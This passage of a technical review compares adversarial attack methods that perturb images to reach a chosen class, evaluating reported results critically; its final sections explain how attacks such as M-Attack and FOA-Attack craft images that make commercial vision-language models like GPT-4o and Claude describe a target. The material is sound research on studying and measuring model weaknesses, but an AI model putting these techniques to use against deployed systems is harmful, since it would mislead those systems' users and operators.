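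C-GSP also seems to need a large perturbation budget. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* compares budgets of 16 and 8, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and results averaged over three victim models. At the smaller budget, C-GSP's success rate fell from 51.5% to 6.3%, and TTP's fell from 64.9% to 29.5%. Yang and colleagues had reported a smaller drop for C-GSP, from 61.9% to 36.1%, with Inception v3 as the surrogate and VGG16 as the victim.

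### Smoothing during training

C-GSP blurs its perturbation with a small Gaussian filter, both when training the generator and when using it. Blurring cannot push a value beyond the budget. Yang and colleagues compared this with CDA without blur and CDA with blur applied only after training. The table shows average targeted success for eight classes, with Inception v3 as the surrogate.

| Attack | Blur | Six ordinary victims | Three adversarially trained victims |
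|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | None | 45.1% | 1.6% |
| CDA | After training | 22.6% | 5.1% |
| C-GSP | During and after training | 51.1% | 36.4% |

The results resemble what Sharma and colleagues found in 2019. C-GSP beats unblurred CDA by 6 points on ordinary networks and by almost 35 on adversarially trained ones. A generator trained with the blur can learn patterns that survive it, whereas adding the blur after training damages patterns that depend on fine detail. With a ResNet-152 as the surrogate, adding it after training even lowered CDA's success on adversarially trained victims, from 14.3% to 5.8%. The two attacks also keep to the perturbation budget in different ways, so the blur may not fully explain C-GSP's results.

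### TTAA: matching labels and features

*Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combined TTP's label matching with a feature loss. Its attack, TTAA, passes the surrogate's feature maps at one layer to a small network called the feature discriminator. This network learns to output 1 for photographs of the target class and 0 for altered photographs. The generator learns to alter photographs so that the discriminator outputs 1 for them too.

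The discriminator resembles the auxiliary classifiers of FDA, but it keeps training alongside the generator. Generated features that fool it become new training examples of what to reject, so the generator has to find another way to fool it or produce more realistic features.

TTAA also sets random squares of the perturbation to zero during training, which discourages the generator from concentrating its pattern in one part of the image. Wang, Yang and colleagues do not describe a smoothing step.

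The tests covered three classes: great grey owl, goose and French bulldog. TTAA had the highest success rate in 14 of 18 pairings of surrogate and victim. It reached 90.5% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, against 78.6% for TTP, and 95.1% from VGG19 to DenseNet-121, against 41.2% for TTP. On three pairings, label matching alone had the lowest success rate. Adding the feature loss raised the rate substantially, and adding the random squares raised it further. This is fairly direct evidence that a feature loss can help a generator.

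Training the generator on paintings instead of ImageNet photographs cut TTAA's success in the VGG19 pairing from 95.1% to 39.1%, below TTP's 42.5%, which had hardly changed. TTAA's success from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 fell only to 81.0%. The large gain with VGG19 thus seems to depend on training photographs similar to those under attack.

TTAA's results on adversarially trained networks, also obtained with paintings, should be read with similar caution. With ResNet-50 as the source model, TTAA reached 63.8% on a defended VGG19, only about 3 points below its result on an ordinary VGG19. TTP reached 56.4% on the same defended network, although it had almost completely failed against defended versions of ResNet-50 in its own paper. The defended networks in the TTAA study were probably much less robust than those in the TTP paper.

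### LFAA filters the photograph

Wang, Shi and Wang (2023), in *LFAA*, adopted C-GSP's generator, which takes an image and a class, and trained it with cross-entropy. They added its output to a blurred copy of the photograph:

$$x_{adv} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big( G(x, c) + W * x \big).$$

Here $c$ is the target class and $W$ is a Gaussian low-pass filter. The clipping step keeps every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its value in the original, unblurred photograph. The filter is $4k+1$ by $4k+1$ pixels, with a standard deviation of $k$ pixels. Wang, Shi and Wang chose $k=4$, so their filter is 17 by 17 pixels.

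Subtracting the original photograph gives the perturbation before clipping:

$$G(x,c) + W*x - x \;=\; G(x,c) - (x - W*x).$$

The term $x - W*x$ is the fine detail, or high frequencies, that the blur removes from the photograph. LFAA therefore replaces the photograph's high frequencies with the generator's pattern.

For example, suppose a pixel has the value 110 and the blurred photograph has the value 100 at the same place. LFAA lowers the pixel by 10 if the generator outputs 0 there and raises it by 10 if the generator outputs 20. At a sharp edge, the pixel might be 140 and the blurred value 100. Removing all the detail would lower the pixel by 40, but clipping limits the change to 16, so part of the edge remains.

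This formula does not restrict the perturbation to low frequencies. If the generator output were zero, the perturbation before clipping would consist entirely of the photograph's high frequencies with their signs reversed. The generator may also add fine patterns, and clipping can create more. Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, masked the perturbation itself. The LFAA paper's title refers to "low-frequency perturbations", but according to its text, the generator supplies high-frequency texture of the target class as well as noise that distorts the photograph's low frequencies.

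The other generator attacks smooth different things:

| Attack | Perturbation before clipping | What the attack blurs |
|---|---|---|
| TTP | $W*G(x) - x$ | The generator's output, which is a whole image (3 by 3 filter) |
| C-GSP | $\epsilon\, W*\tanh(f)$ | The perturbation (3 by 3 filter) |
| TTAA | $G(x)$ | Nothing |
| LFAA | $G(x,c) - (x - W*x)$ | The photograph (17 by 17 filter) |

C-GSP, LFAA's main rival, is the only one of the four methods that blurs the perturbation, so it restricts high frequencies more directly than LFAA does. TTP's formula is closer to LFAA's because it also subtracts the original photograph and replaces it with a partly smoothed image.

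The filter also doesn't make any new perturbation possible. A generator without it could output $G(x,c) - (x - W*x)$ and produce the same image. The generator receives the photograph as input, and blurring is easy for a convolutional network to learn. The filter can still change which perturbations the generator learns, because it removes much of the photograph's texture and leaves the generator mainly to add the target's. ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture, so removing it would weaken the evidence for the correct class, much as FDA's "minimise source" term did.

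### The pilot test

Wang, Shi and Wang motivated the method with a test that involved no generator or surrogate. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and replaced the fine detail of each with the fine detail of one photograph $z$ of a bull mastiff:

$$W*x + (z - W*z).$$

Five networks then classified the results.

| Network | Error rate | Share classified as bull mastiff |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 21.4% | 6.1% |
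| DenseNet-121 | 40.1% | 0.3% |
| VGG19 | 35.4% | 1.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 41.5% | 0.4% |
| Inception v3 | 32.5% | 0.9% |

Only ResNet-101 classified the attacked images as the target class with any regularity. Wang, Shi and Wang call the targeted results unsatisfactory but note that they beat some existing attacks, including the momentum attack. The momentum attack is a weak baseline, since it succeeds less than 1% of the time on every victim model in their main test.

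The error rates may also overstate the effect of the swap. Naseer and colleagues report error rates of about 24 to 26% on unaltered ImageNet photographs for ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG19. If the pilot test counted these ordinary mistakes, the swap added perhaps 15 percentage points for DenseNet-121 and 10 for VGG19, and it may have had almost no effect on ResNet-101. The test suggests that foreign texture can confuse a network, but one photograph's texture rarely carries enough of the target class to change the answer to that class, so a generator has to supply the rest.

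### The main results

Wang, Shi and Wang trained the generators on 10,000 photographs. The main experiment used four randomly chosen target classes, 1,000 validation photographs and a budget of 16. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LFAA reached 80.1% on DenseNet-121, 66.6% on VGG19, 38.9% on Inception v3, 33.8% on Inception v4 and 15.2% on Inception-ResNet v2. It averaged 46.9%, compared with 31.4% for C-GSP.

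The abstract advertises an improvement of 3.2 to 15.5 points over the best earlier methods. Each end of this range is LFAA's average lead over C-GSP across five victims, for one surrogate:

| Surrogate | Logit | C-GSP | LFAA | LFAA's average lead over C-GSP | Range of leads on individual victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.7% | 31.4% | 46.9% | 15.5 points | 3.7 to 30.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.3% | 29.0% | 44.0% | 15.0 points | 3.6 to 21.3 |
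| VGG19 | 1.3% | 12.7% | 15.9% | 3.2 points | −4.0 to 9.9 |

Individual model pairs show both larger gains than the averages and one loss. LFAA beat C-GSP by 30.4 points from ResNet-50 to VGG19 but lost by 4 points from VGG19 to Inception v4, where LFAA reached 7.7% and C-GSP 11.7%. LFAA won the other 14 pairings, so its advantage over this version of C-GSP is consistent, although it nearly disappears with VGG19 as the surrogate.

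Another test used 100 random target classes, split between two generators. With DenseNet-121 as the source model, LFAA averaged 21.8% success over the five victim models, against 9.2% for C-GSP and 3.1% for the logit attack. Its lead on individual victims ranged from 6.4 to 21.8 points. Both generator attacks had less than half the success rate they had with four classes, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that a shared generator has limited capacity.

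This test also shows signs of copying errors. The momentum attack and Po+Trip have identical success rates on all five victim models, and the translation-invariant method has the same figures as in the four-class test. The errors do not affect the figures for LFAA and C-GSP, but they make those for the iterative baselines harder to trust.

Wang, Shi and Wang also attacked Google Cloud Vision. They show an image perturbed to be classified as "rock snake" that the service labelled "snake", but they give no success rate.

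### Defended victims

LFAA and C-GSP also attacked seven defences, using ResNet-50 as the source model. Two of the defences are adversarially trained networks, three transform the image before classifying it, and two try to remove the perturbation.

| Defence | C-GSP | LFAA |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained Inception v3 | 15.9% | 24.2% |
| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.5% | 18.2% |
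| Random resizing and padding | 38.3% | 57.5% |
| Random changes such as rotation and zoom (NIPS-r3) | 37.1% | 57.1% |
| Feature distillation, a form of JPEG compression | about 16% | about 22% |
| Trained denoiser (HGD) | 62.0% | 68.6% |
| Trained purifier (NRP) | 13.2% | 10.1% |
| Average | 29.4% | 36.8% |

The figures for feature distillation follow from the averages. C-GSP won against the purifier and one of the adversarially trained networks.

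LFAA averages 21.2% on the two adversarially trained networks, compared with 19.7% for C-GSP. If LFAA's success came from low-frequency perturbations, its advantage should be clearest on these networks, because Sharma and colleagues found that such perturbations help most there. Its clearest gains are instead against random changes to the image, which suggests that its patterns remain recognisable when they move or change size. This could be because the patterns repeat across the image, as Wang, Shi and Wang report for both attacks.

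### Baselines that are too weak

Wang, Shi and Wang report a targeted success rate of 9.8% for the logit attack from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. Zhao and colleagues report 72.5% for the same architectures and budget. In an independent test in *Everywhere Attack*, with random target classes and only 200 steps, the logit attack reached 70.0%.

The gap may exist because the LFAA test left out random resizing, on which Zhao and colleagues' version of the logit attack depends heavily. Harder target classes cannot plausibly explain a gap this large, since the logit attack still reached 51.6% in the same later study when each photograph's target was the class that seemed least likely for it. Too few steps are also an unlikely explanation, because Zhao and colleagues' version had reached 29.3% after only 20 steps.

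With Zhao and colleagues' figures for the logit attack, LFAA still leads, but its lead on DenseNet-121 shrinks from 70 points to about 8. On Inception v3, LFAA's 38.9% remains far above the logit attack's 9.4%. The photographs and target classes differ, so these gaps are only rough guides.

LFAA's comparison also omits TTP, which was published two years earlier and outperformed CDA and all the iterative attacks in its own study. Both papers include CDA and six of the same surrogate-victim pairs, so CDA can serve as a baseline for comparing LFAA with TTP.

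| Surrogate → victim | CDA in the TTP study | TTP | CDA in the LFAA study | LFAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 73.6% | 81.6% | 29.2% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG19 | 64.6% | 78.2% | 35.1% | 66.6% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 54.3% | 68.7% | 55.6% | 72.9% |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG19 | 42.8% | 58.9% | 27.3% | 48.7% |
| VGG19 → ResNet-50 | 16.2% | 45.9% | 10.3% | 29.6% |
| VGG19 → DenseNet-121 | 16.3% | 45.8% | 12.3% | 29.3% |

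TTP's figure is higher than LFAA's in five of the six pairings. But CDA's figures are also lower in the LFAA study than in the TTP study in five pairings, sometimes by a wide margin. The four classes in the LFAA study may have been harder, in which case LFAA would compare better with TTP than these numbers suggest. CDA may also have trained poorly there, since it reached the target on its own surrogate, ResNet-50, only 77.3% of the time, compared with 96.3% in the TTP study. We therefore can't rank LFAA and TTP from this table, but it does show that beating C-GSP and CDA in the LFAA study is not enough to establish LFAA as the strongest generator attack of its time.

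LFAA uses cross-entropy without a temperature, so it might also gain from the change with which Weng and colleagues improved on TTP.

### What the filter contributes

Wang, Shi and Wang describe no run in which they removed only the filter. Their closest comparison is with C-GSP, which uses the same generator design and loss. But LFAA also replaces the hyperbolic tangent with clipping, drops C-GSP's blur of the perturbation, and uses a learning rate 25 times the one Yang and colleagues chose for C-GSP. Any of these differences could account for part of LFAA's 15-point lead.

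The test of filter sizes offers some indirect evidence that a stronger filter helps up to a point, at least on ResNet-50. As $k$ shrinks, the filter removes less of the photograph's detail, and LFAA approaches an ordinary generator attack with clipping. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, success on ResNet-50 was unsatisfactory when $k$ was 3 or less. Success on VGG19 and Inception v3 dropped sharply when $k$ was above 5. The best average over six networks was at $k=4$, though that setting did poorly on some of them.

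The researchers chose the $k$ with the best average result on the same six networks used in the main results, which gives LFAA a small advantage over attacks without a setting tuned this way. The best size also differs between victims, so the peak at one value could partly reflect chance differences between training runs.

A cleaner experiment would train the same generator several times with and without the filter, using the same photographs, projection and learning rate. A third version could blur the generator's output instead of the photograph. If only filtering the photograph helped, the benefit would come from removing the original texture. If blurring the output worked as well or better, the benefit would come from low-frequency perturbations.

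## Changing the surrogate's features during the attack, 2021 to 2025

After the 2021 re-evaluation, several of the strongest new attacks still computed their loss on the surrogate's output but changed the surrogate itself. Some disturb its feature maps during the attack, and others use a surrogate whose training gave it different features. Losses on intermediate features were still used, but mainly as additions to an output-layer attack.

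### Clean Feature Mixup

The simplified formula given earlier for Clean Feature Mixup used a single random weight. In full, the method from *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* gives each channel its own weight, so a layer that mixes passes on

$$f_l' = (1-\alpha)\odot f_l(x+\delta) + \alpha\odot f_l(z)$$

Here $z$ is a random photograph from a batch of 20, possibly $x$ itself. The vector $\alpha$ holds one random number between 0 and 0.75 for each channel, and $\odot$ multiplies each channel by its own number. At every step, each eligible layer has a 10% chance of mixing. The method excludes early layers because their features change a lot when the image is resized, so mixing them disrupts the attack too much.

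Suppose a layer has two channels with one value each, and the layers above it predict the target class whenever the two values add up to more than 4. The clean photograph produces (0, 0). One perturbation changes this to (8, 0), and another changes it to (4, 4).

| Random ratios | First perturbation becomes | Second perturbation becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.1 | (2, 0), misses the target | (1, 3.6), reaches it |
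| 0.1 and 0.75 | (7.2, 0), reaches it | (3.6, 1), reaches it |

The perturbation that uses both channels survives either disturbance. It is also more likely to succeed on a victim that hardly responds to the first feature. The example depends on the threshold, because both perturbations would do equally well on average if the target's score were just the sum of the two values.

The researchers describe the stored features as competitors. An image's own clean features pull the prediction back towards the correct class, and another photograph's features pull it towards a different class. They tested variants with a slightly robust ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ten victim models that are hard to attack. Every attack below uses the logit loss, momentum, gradient smoothing and random resizing.

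| What the attack mixes in | Average targeted success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.0% |
| Pixels of other images (the Admix method) | 45.5% |
| Clean features of the image itself | 55.7% |
| Features of other images that are also under attack | 59.2% |
| Clean features of random images | 61.9% |

Most of the 21 points gained come from mixing in another image's features inside the network, which works much better than mixing pixels. Using clean features rather than those of images under attack accounts for less than 3 points, and giving each channel its own mixing ratio adds about one.

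### Feature Tuning Mixup

Liang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup*, argued that random clean features are a blunt obstacle because nobody has chosen them to counter the perturbation at hand. Their method adds a second disturbance $r$ to the feature maps and optimises it against the attack:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{r}\; J(x+\delta,\, y^*;\, r).$$

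$J$ is the logit loss, computed while $r$ is added to the surrogate's features. The inner maximisation changes $r$ to lower the target's logit, and the outer minimisation changes $\delta$ to raise it. Adversarial training has the same structure, but the defender minimises over the network's weights, which stay fixed here.

Fully solving the inner problem at every step would be slow, so Liang and colleagues keep $r$ from the previous step and improve it with a single gradient step, in about a tenth of the eligible layers at a time. The gradient comes from the same backward pass that updates the image. They limit the disturbance at each layer to 1% of the feature map's length, so a feature map of length 50 moves by at most 0.5. The layers selected for updating then mix in clean features as before.

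The clean features are still essential to the attack, but they also make it less stable. When every eligible layer mixed them in at every step, the surrogate classified only 3.8% of ordinary photographs correctly, and the attack almost always failed. When the optimised disturbance acted on every layer without clean features, accuracy was still 65.3%.

### Truncated feature mixing

In the paper that introduced normalised logit calibration, Weng and colleagues also changed what the attack mixes in. They write each clean feature map as a table with one row per channel and one column per position. Singular value decomposition then splits the table into a sum of simple patterns, each with its own strength, and the method removes the strongest one:

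$$X' = X - s_1 u_1 v_1^\top .$$

For two channels and two positions, the table might be

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&3\\3&5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4&4\\4&4\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first part is the strongest pattern, a response shared by both channels everywhere, and the attack mixes in only the second. Earlier work on explaining classifiers had found that the strongest pattern contributes most to a network's own prediction. Weng and colleagues therefore expected the remainder to be less tied to the surrogate. (Their printed mixing formula swaps the two weights, probably by mistake, since they say they follow Clean Feature Mixup.)

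### Success rates and running time

All three methods use the same 1,000 contest images, a budget of 16 and 300 steps. The published averages for convolutional networks include the surrogate itself, where success is almost certain. The table excludes the surrogate, leaving nine convolutional victims for each surrogate, plus five vision transformers. The last column gives the seconds per image that Liang and colleagues measured with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

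| Attack | ResNet-50 → convolutional | ResNet-50 → transformers | Inception v3 → convolutional | Inception v3 → transformers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing only | 44.0% | 5.7% | 4.9% | 0.7% | 1.23 |
| Rendering the image on 3D objects (ODI) | 66.0% | 20.4% | 21.7% | 5.0% | 4.38 |
| Clean Feature Mixup | 72.0% | 21.8% | 32.9% | 9.0% | 1.39 |
| Truncated feature mixing | 72.9% | 22.6% | 34.7% | 11.7% | not given |
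| Truncated mixing with the calibrated loss | 78.5% | 25.1% | 34.4% | 12.8% | not given |
| Feature Tuning Mixup | 75.1% | 26.7% | 36.7% | 11.4% | 1.54 |
| Feature Tuning Mixup, two copies of the surrogate | 77.4% | 29.8% | 46.2% | 15.3% | 2.92 |

Clean Feature Mixup provides most of the improvement and takes only 13% longer than the plain attack. It raises success from ResNet-50 to other convolutional networks by 28 points, while the optimised disturbance adds 3 more and truncation adds 1. The later papers repeat the published figures for Clean Feature Mixup exactly, so both comparisons depend on one set of results, and a one-point lead could be due to chance. Truncation helped more on CIFAR-10 against an ensemble of networks trained to resist transfer, where it raised success from 59.3% to 69.9% and took about 5% more computing time.

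The calibrated loss adds more than truncation does when the surrogate is ResNet-50, but it makes little difference with Inception v3. Running Feature Tuning Mixup on two copies of the surrogate, each with its own disturbances, doubles the time. The extra copy does not account for all of the method's lead, since Liang and colleagues report that two copies with their method do better than five with Clean Feature Mixup.

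The averages for transformers combine very different results. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Feature Tuning Mixup reached 52.9% on LeViT, which borrows from the design of convolutional networks, but only 5.9% on the original Vision Transformer. Using ResNet-50 and Inception v3 together as surrogates raised the Vision Transformer result to 14.5%. Adding scaled copies of the image and a second copy of each surrogate raised it to 27.3%, with the attack taking 43 seconds per image.

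### The case against intermediate-layer losses

Liang and colleagues did not compare their method with attacks whose loss uses a particular intermediate layer, because they consider such losses hard to apply to targeted attacks. Some of these attacks, such as the Feature Importance-aware Attack, use the image's correct class to decide which features matter, while a targeted attack aims for the target class. The Intermediate Level Attack needs an existing adversarial example to guide it, so it can't work alone. They add that the Activation Attack may depend on which target photograph the attacker picks. They excluded the Feature Distribution Attack because it needs training data.

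These objections apply to only some designs. An attacker can measure which features matter for the target class rather than the correct class, and can produce a targeted example in seconds. Two later kinds of attack show that a feature loss can improve targeted transfer without extra training data. Liang and colleagues included one of these attacks, self-universality, among their baselines.

### Self-universality

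A universal perturbation works on many photographs. The researchers behind *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* noticed that attacks whose perturbations carry over better to other photographs also transfer better between networks. To get a similar effect from a single photograph, they apply the same perturbation to the whole image and to a random crop. The crop $c(x)$ covers a tenth of the image and is enlarged to full size. The attack minimises

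$$J(x+\delta, y^*) + J(c(x)+\delta, y^*) - \lambda \cos\!\big(f_l(x+\delta),\, f_l(c(x)+\delta)\big),$$

where the last term rewards similar features at one layer, and $\lambda$ is 0.001. A photograph of a bulldog and an enlarged patch of grass from its background have little in common. Their features become similar mainly when the perturbation dominates both. The feature term needs no photograph of the target class, because the two output losses already direct the attack towards it.

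The researchers tested the parts separately, using cross-entropy and averaging over four surrogates. Adding crops raised targeted success from 9.8% to 10.9%, and adding the feature term raised it to 15.6%. This is unusually direct evidence that a feature loss helps, because the rest of the attack stayed the same.

The full method helps less when the output loss is better. Over the 12 pairings in the main results, it raises average success from 9.8% to 17.4% with cross-entropy, but only from 22.6% to 25.6% with the logit loss. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they attacked several surrogates together. They suggest this happens because the logit can keep growing while cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so the logit term comes to dominate. They did not test the feature term separately with the logit loss.

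Self-universality also needs many steps to help. In attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 with cross-entropy loss, it lowered the success rate from 27.1% to 6.2% after 20 steps but raised the rate from 44.3% to 54.2% after 300. Liang and colleagues found that it raised the plain attack's average success rate on the nine convolutional victims from 44.0% to 48.5%, far short of Clean Feature Mixup's 72.0%, and took longer.

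### Fine-tuning a finished attack

The Intermediate Level Attack starts from a finished perturbation $\delta_0$ and looks for a new one, $\delta'$, that moves the features at one layer farther in the same direction:

$$\max_{\delta'}\; \big(f_l(x+\delta')-f_l(x)\big)\cdot\big(f_l(x+\delta_0)-f_l(x)\big).$$

If the first attack moved two features by (3, 1), that perturbation scores 10, and a perturbation that moves them by (6, 2) scores 20. The formula does not include the target class, so the new perturbation gets its target from the first attack.

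Zeng, Chen and Peng (2024), in *Enhancing targeted transferability via feature space fine-tuning*, replaced this direction with one based on the classes. Their method measures how strongly each feature $i$ affects the target's logit, averaging over randomly masked copies of the altered image. This gives a weight $w_i^{y^*}$. Measuring the correct class on the clean image in the same way gives $w_i^{y}$. The attacker then takes ten steps to maximise

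$$\sum_i \big(w_i^{y^*} - 0.2\, w_i^{y}\big)\, f_{l,i}(x+\delta').$$

The method therefore answers the objection about the correct class, because the target class has five times the weight.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* compares both methods with a third, which takes a weighted average of the altered images produced during fine-tuning instead of keeping only the last image. The attacks without fine-tuning ran for 200 steps, and the others ran for 160 steps before fine-tuning, so extra running time explains little of the difference. The table averages targeted success over 12 pairings of four convolutional networks.

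| Starting attack | No fine-tuning | Intermediate Level Attack | Feature-space fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 9.8% | 17.0% | 19.6% | 24.6% |
| Logit loss | 21.7% | 26.3% | 27.7% | 30.4% |
| Self-universality | 24.3% | 28.8% | 29.8% | 31.5% |

Every form of fine-tuning raises the average, and the attack that starts weakest gains the most. The simple Intermediate Level Attack adds 4.6 points to the logit attack, so a loss on one layer can help a targeted attack that already uses a good output loss. The class-based weights add one or two more points.

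In the notes to their code, Zeng and colleagues warn that the strength of a fine-tuned attack depends largely on the attack it starts from. They advise against comparing fine-tuning with the logit attack, because cross-entropy with fine-tuning is still weaker than the logit attack. Wang and colleagues make that comparison anyway in their 2026 benchmark, so their ranking is little evidence of how much fine-tuning would add to the logit attack.

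### Slightly robust surrogates

Another way to change the surrogate's features is to train it differently. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon recommended that targeted attacks use surrogates made slightly robust by adversarial training. *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* tests one such surrogate, a ResNet-50 trained on perturbations with a Euclidean length of at most 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of that length spread evenly over an image 224 pixels wide changes each pixel value by less than 0.07 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

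| Surrogate | Feature mixing | Nine convolutional victims | Five transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | None | 44.0% | 5.7% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Clean Feature Mixup | 72.0% | 21.8% |
| Slightly robust ResNet-50 | None | 61.8% | 29.1% |
| Slightly robust ResNet-50 | Clean Feature Mixup | 77.0% | 50.7% |

On transformers, replacing the ordinary surrogate with a robust one multiplies targeted success by five, which is better than adding Clean Feature Mixup to the ordinary surrogate. Researchers who tested a new feature method on a robust surrogate and its baseline on an ordinary one could easily credit the method with the surrogate's gain. The table avoids this problem by reporting all four combinations. On convolutional victims, the gains from the two changes partly overlap, as mixing adds 28 points with the ordinary surrogate and 15 with the robust one. On transformers,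 mixing adds 16 points with the ordinary surrogate and 22 with the robust one, so neither change replaces the other.

The robust surrogate does not help against every victim. Without mixing, it lowered success against VGG16 from 65.4% to 59.7%. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* reports the same pattern for the logit attack. A slightly robust surrogate raised success from 9.1% to 26.1% on Inception v3 and from 70.0% to 78.6% on DenseNet-121, but lowered it from 61.9% to 55.9% on VGG16. Feature-space fine-tuning then lowered success on DenseNet-121 to 76.0% but raised it on the other two victims.

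*Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks with Model Self-Enhancement* aims to make the surrogate generalise better, partly by training it to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself. As with robust training, any gain comes from the surrogate rather than from a feature loss.

*Defense That Attacks*, from December 2025, tests robust surrogates on a wider range of architectures, but only with untargeted attacks. It trains 36 architectures adversarially and compares them with ordinary versions. The transfer tests use four of these architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims, with a budget of 16. The table shows the victims' average accuracy after the attack, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

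| Surrogate | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Robust surrogates help most against robust victims. On average, this advantage holds whether the surrogate and victim are both convolutional networks, both transformers, or one of each. Against ordinary victims, which most targeted studies use, robust surrogates lower accuracy by only about 6 points.

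The researchers suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely on features that other networks share. In their example, a robust DenseNet-121 responds mainly to an ostrich's head, body and legs, while an ordinary one responds to feather texture and background. That would explain why robust surrogates can also help targeted attacks, but the evidence is a few example images. These surrogates are also much more robust than the ones in the targeted tests. Their training allowed every pixel value to change by 2, which gives a Euclidean length up to about 30 times the 0.1 used for the surrogates in the targeted tests. The results therefore don't show how much robustness is best for reaching a chosen class.

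## Combining features and frequencies, 2024 to 2026

Clean Feature Mixup and its successors changed the surrogate's features without separating them by frequency, while LFAA filtered the photograph and used no intermediate features. Researchers began combining the two ideas in 2024. The leading targeted attack that combines them was aimed at vision-language models such as GPT and Claude, which take an image and answer in words. Attacks on these models have different targets and measures of success from those on ImageNet, so the results are not comparable.

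### From a class label to a description

A vision-language model has no fixed list of classes. It usually contains an image encoder, which turns the picture into vectors called embeddings, and a language model that reads them and writes the answer. An attacker who wants a photograph of a dog described as a fire truck could try to force one exact sentence. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, consider this intractable and instead choose a target image $z$ that fits the sentence. With a surrogate encoder $f$, the attack solves

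$$\max_\delta \; \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(z)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

The surrogates are mostly versions of CLIP, a family of public encoders trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. The attack works if pictures with similar embeddings in the surrogates also have similar embeddings in the victim's encoder. In experiments with an earlier attack, AttackVLM (2023), matching the image to another image transferred better than matching it directly to the target sentence, which CLIP also allows.

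The Activation Attack also copied the features of one photograph, and it rarely reached the target class on ImageNet. The task is probably easier here because an encoder trained on captions should represent what a picture shows more than its incidental details, and because the tests accept partial matches.

### Who decides whether the attack worked

Li and colleagues have the victim model describe both the altered image and the target image. Another language model then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and the attack succeeds if the score exceeds 0.3. The rating instructions define 0.3 to 0.5 as the same general theme with different descriptions, and 0.5 to 0.7 as the same subject with a different perspective or missing details. An attack could therefore count as successful if the victim describes a bus when the target image shows a fire truck.

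Targeted success on ImageNet requires one exact class out of 1,000, and nobody has to judge it. The success rate here depends heavily on the threshold, as Li and colleagues found when they tested their attack, M-Attack, on 1,000 images:

| Score must exceed | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% |
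| 0.9 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

The paper's subtitle advertises success rates over 90%, which come from 100 images at the lowest threshold.

As a second measure, Li and colleagues labelled each target image with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and used GPT-4o to check for them in the victim model's description. GPT-4o was also the victim model in this test, and its descriptions contained at least one keyword for 82% of images but every keyword for only 13%.

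Other researchers define success differently. *Improving Adversarial Transferability in MLLMs via Dynamic Vision-Language Alignment Attack* (2025) counts an attack as successful only if the output matches the target text exactly. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports fooling and targeted success separately, and the gap between them resembles the one on ImageNet. M-Attack fooled the open model UniDiffuser on 73.3% of images but reached the target on 23.1%.

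### Matching crops and patches

At each step, M-Attack enlarges a random crop of the attacked image and matches its embedding to that of the target image or a crop of it. Li and colleagues had noticed that earlier attacks spread their changes almost evenly across the image, and that victim models often described the failed images in vague words such as "blurry". Cropping forces many parts of the image to carry recognisable pieces of the target. Without cropping, the altered image's embedding came closest to the target's on the surrogate models, but the attack had the lowest success rate on the victim models. Random resizing reduces the same kind of overfitting to surrogates in attacks on classifiers.

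M-Attack uses only one summary vector per image. Most of these encoders are vision transformers, which also produce a vector for each square patch of the image. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, added these patch vectors in their FOA-Attack. They group each image's patch vectors into a few clusters, then match the cluster centres $u_a$ of the altered image to the centres $v_b$ of the target at the lowest total cost:

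$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{a,b} \pi_{ab}\,\big(1-\cos(u_a, v_b)\big).$$

The weight $\pi_{ab}$ is the share of centre $a$ assigned to centre $b$. If both images contain a dog and some grass, the optimal assignment pairs the dog in one image with the dog in the other, wherever each appears. Gao and colleagues also used feature statistics that ignore position, so that images could be compared even when their objects are in different places.

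On 1,000 images with a threshold of 0.5, FOA-Attack raised success from 60.3% to 75.1% on GPT-4o and from 8.9% to 15.8% on Claude 3.7. Part of this gain may come from a second attempt, because Jia and colleagues start with three clusters and switch to five if the attack fails. In a test on 100 images, M-Attack reached 73% on GPT-4o, while FOA-Attack reached 76% with three clusters and 81% with both settings. Their printed algorithm leaves out the retry, so it is unclear how the attacker would detect a failure without querying the victim.

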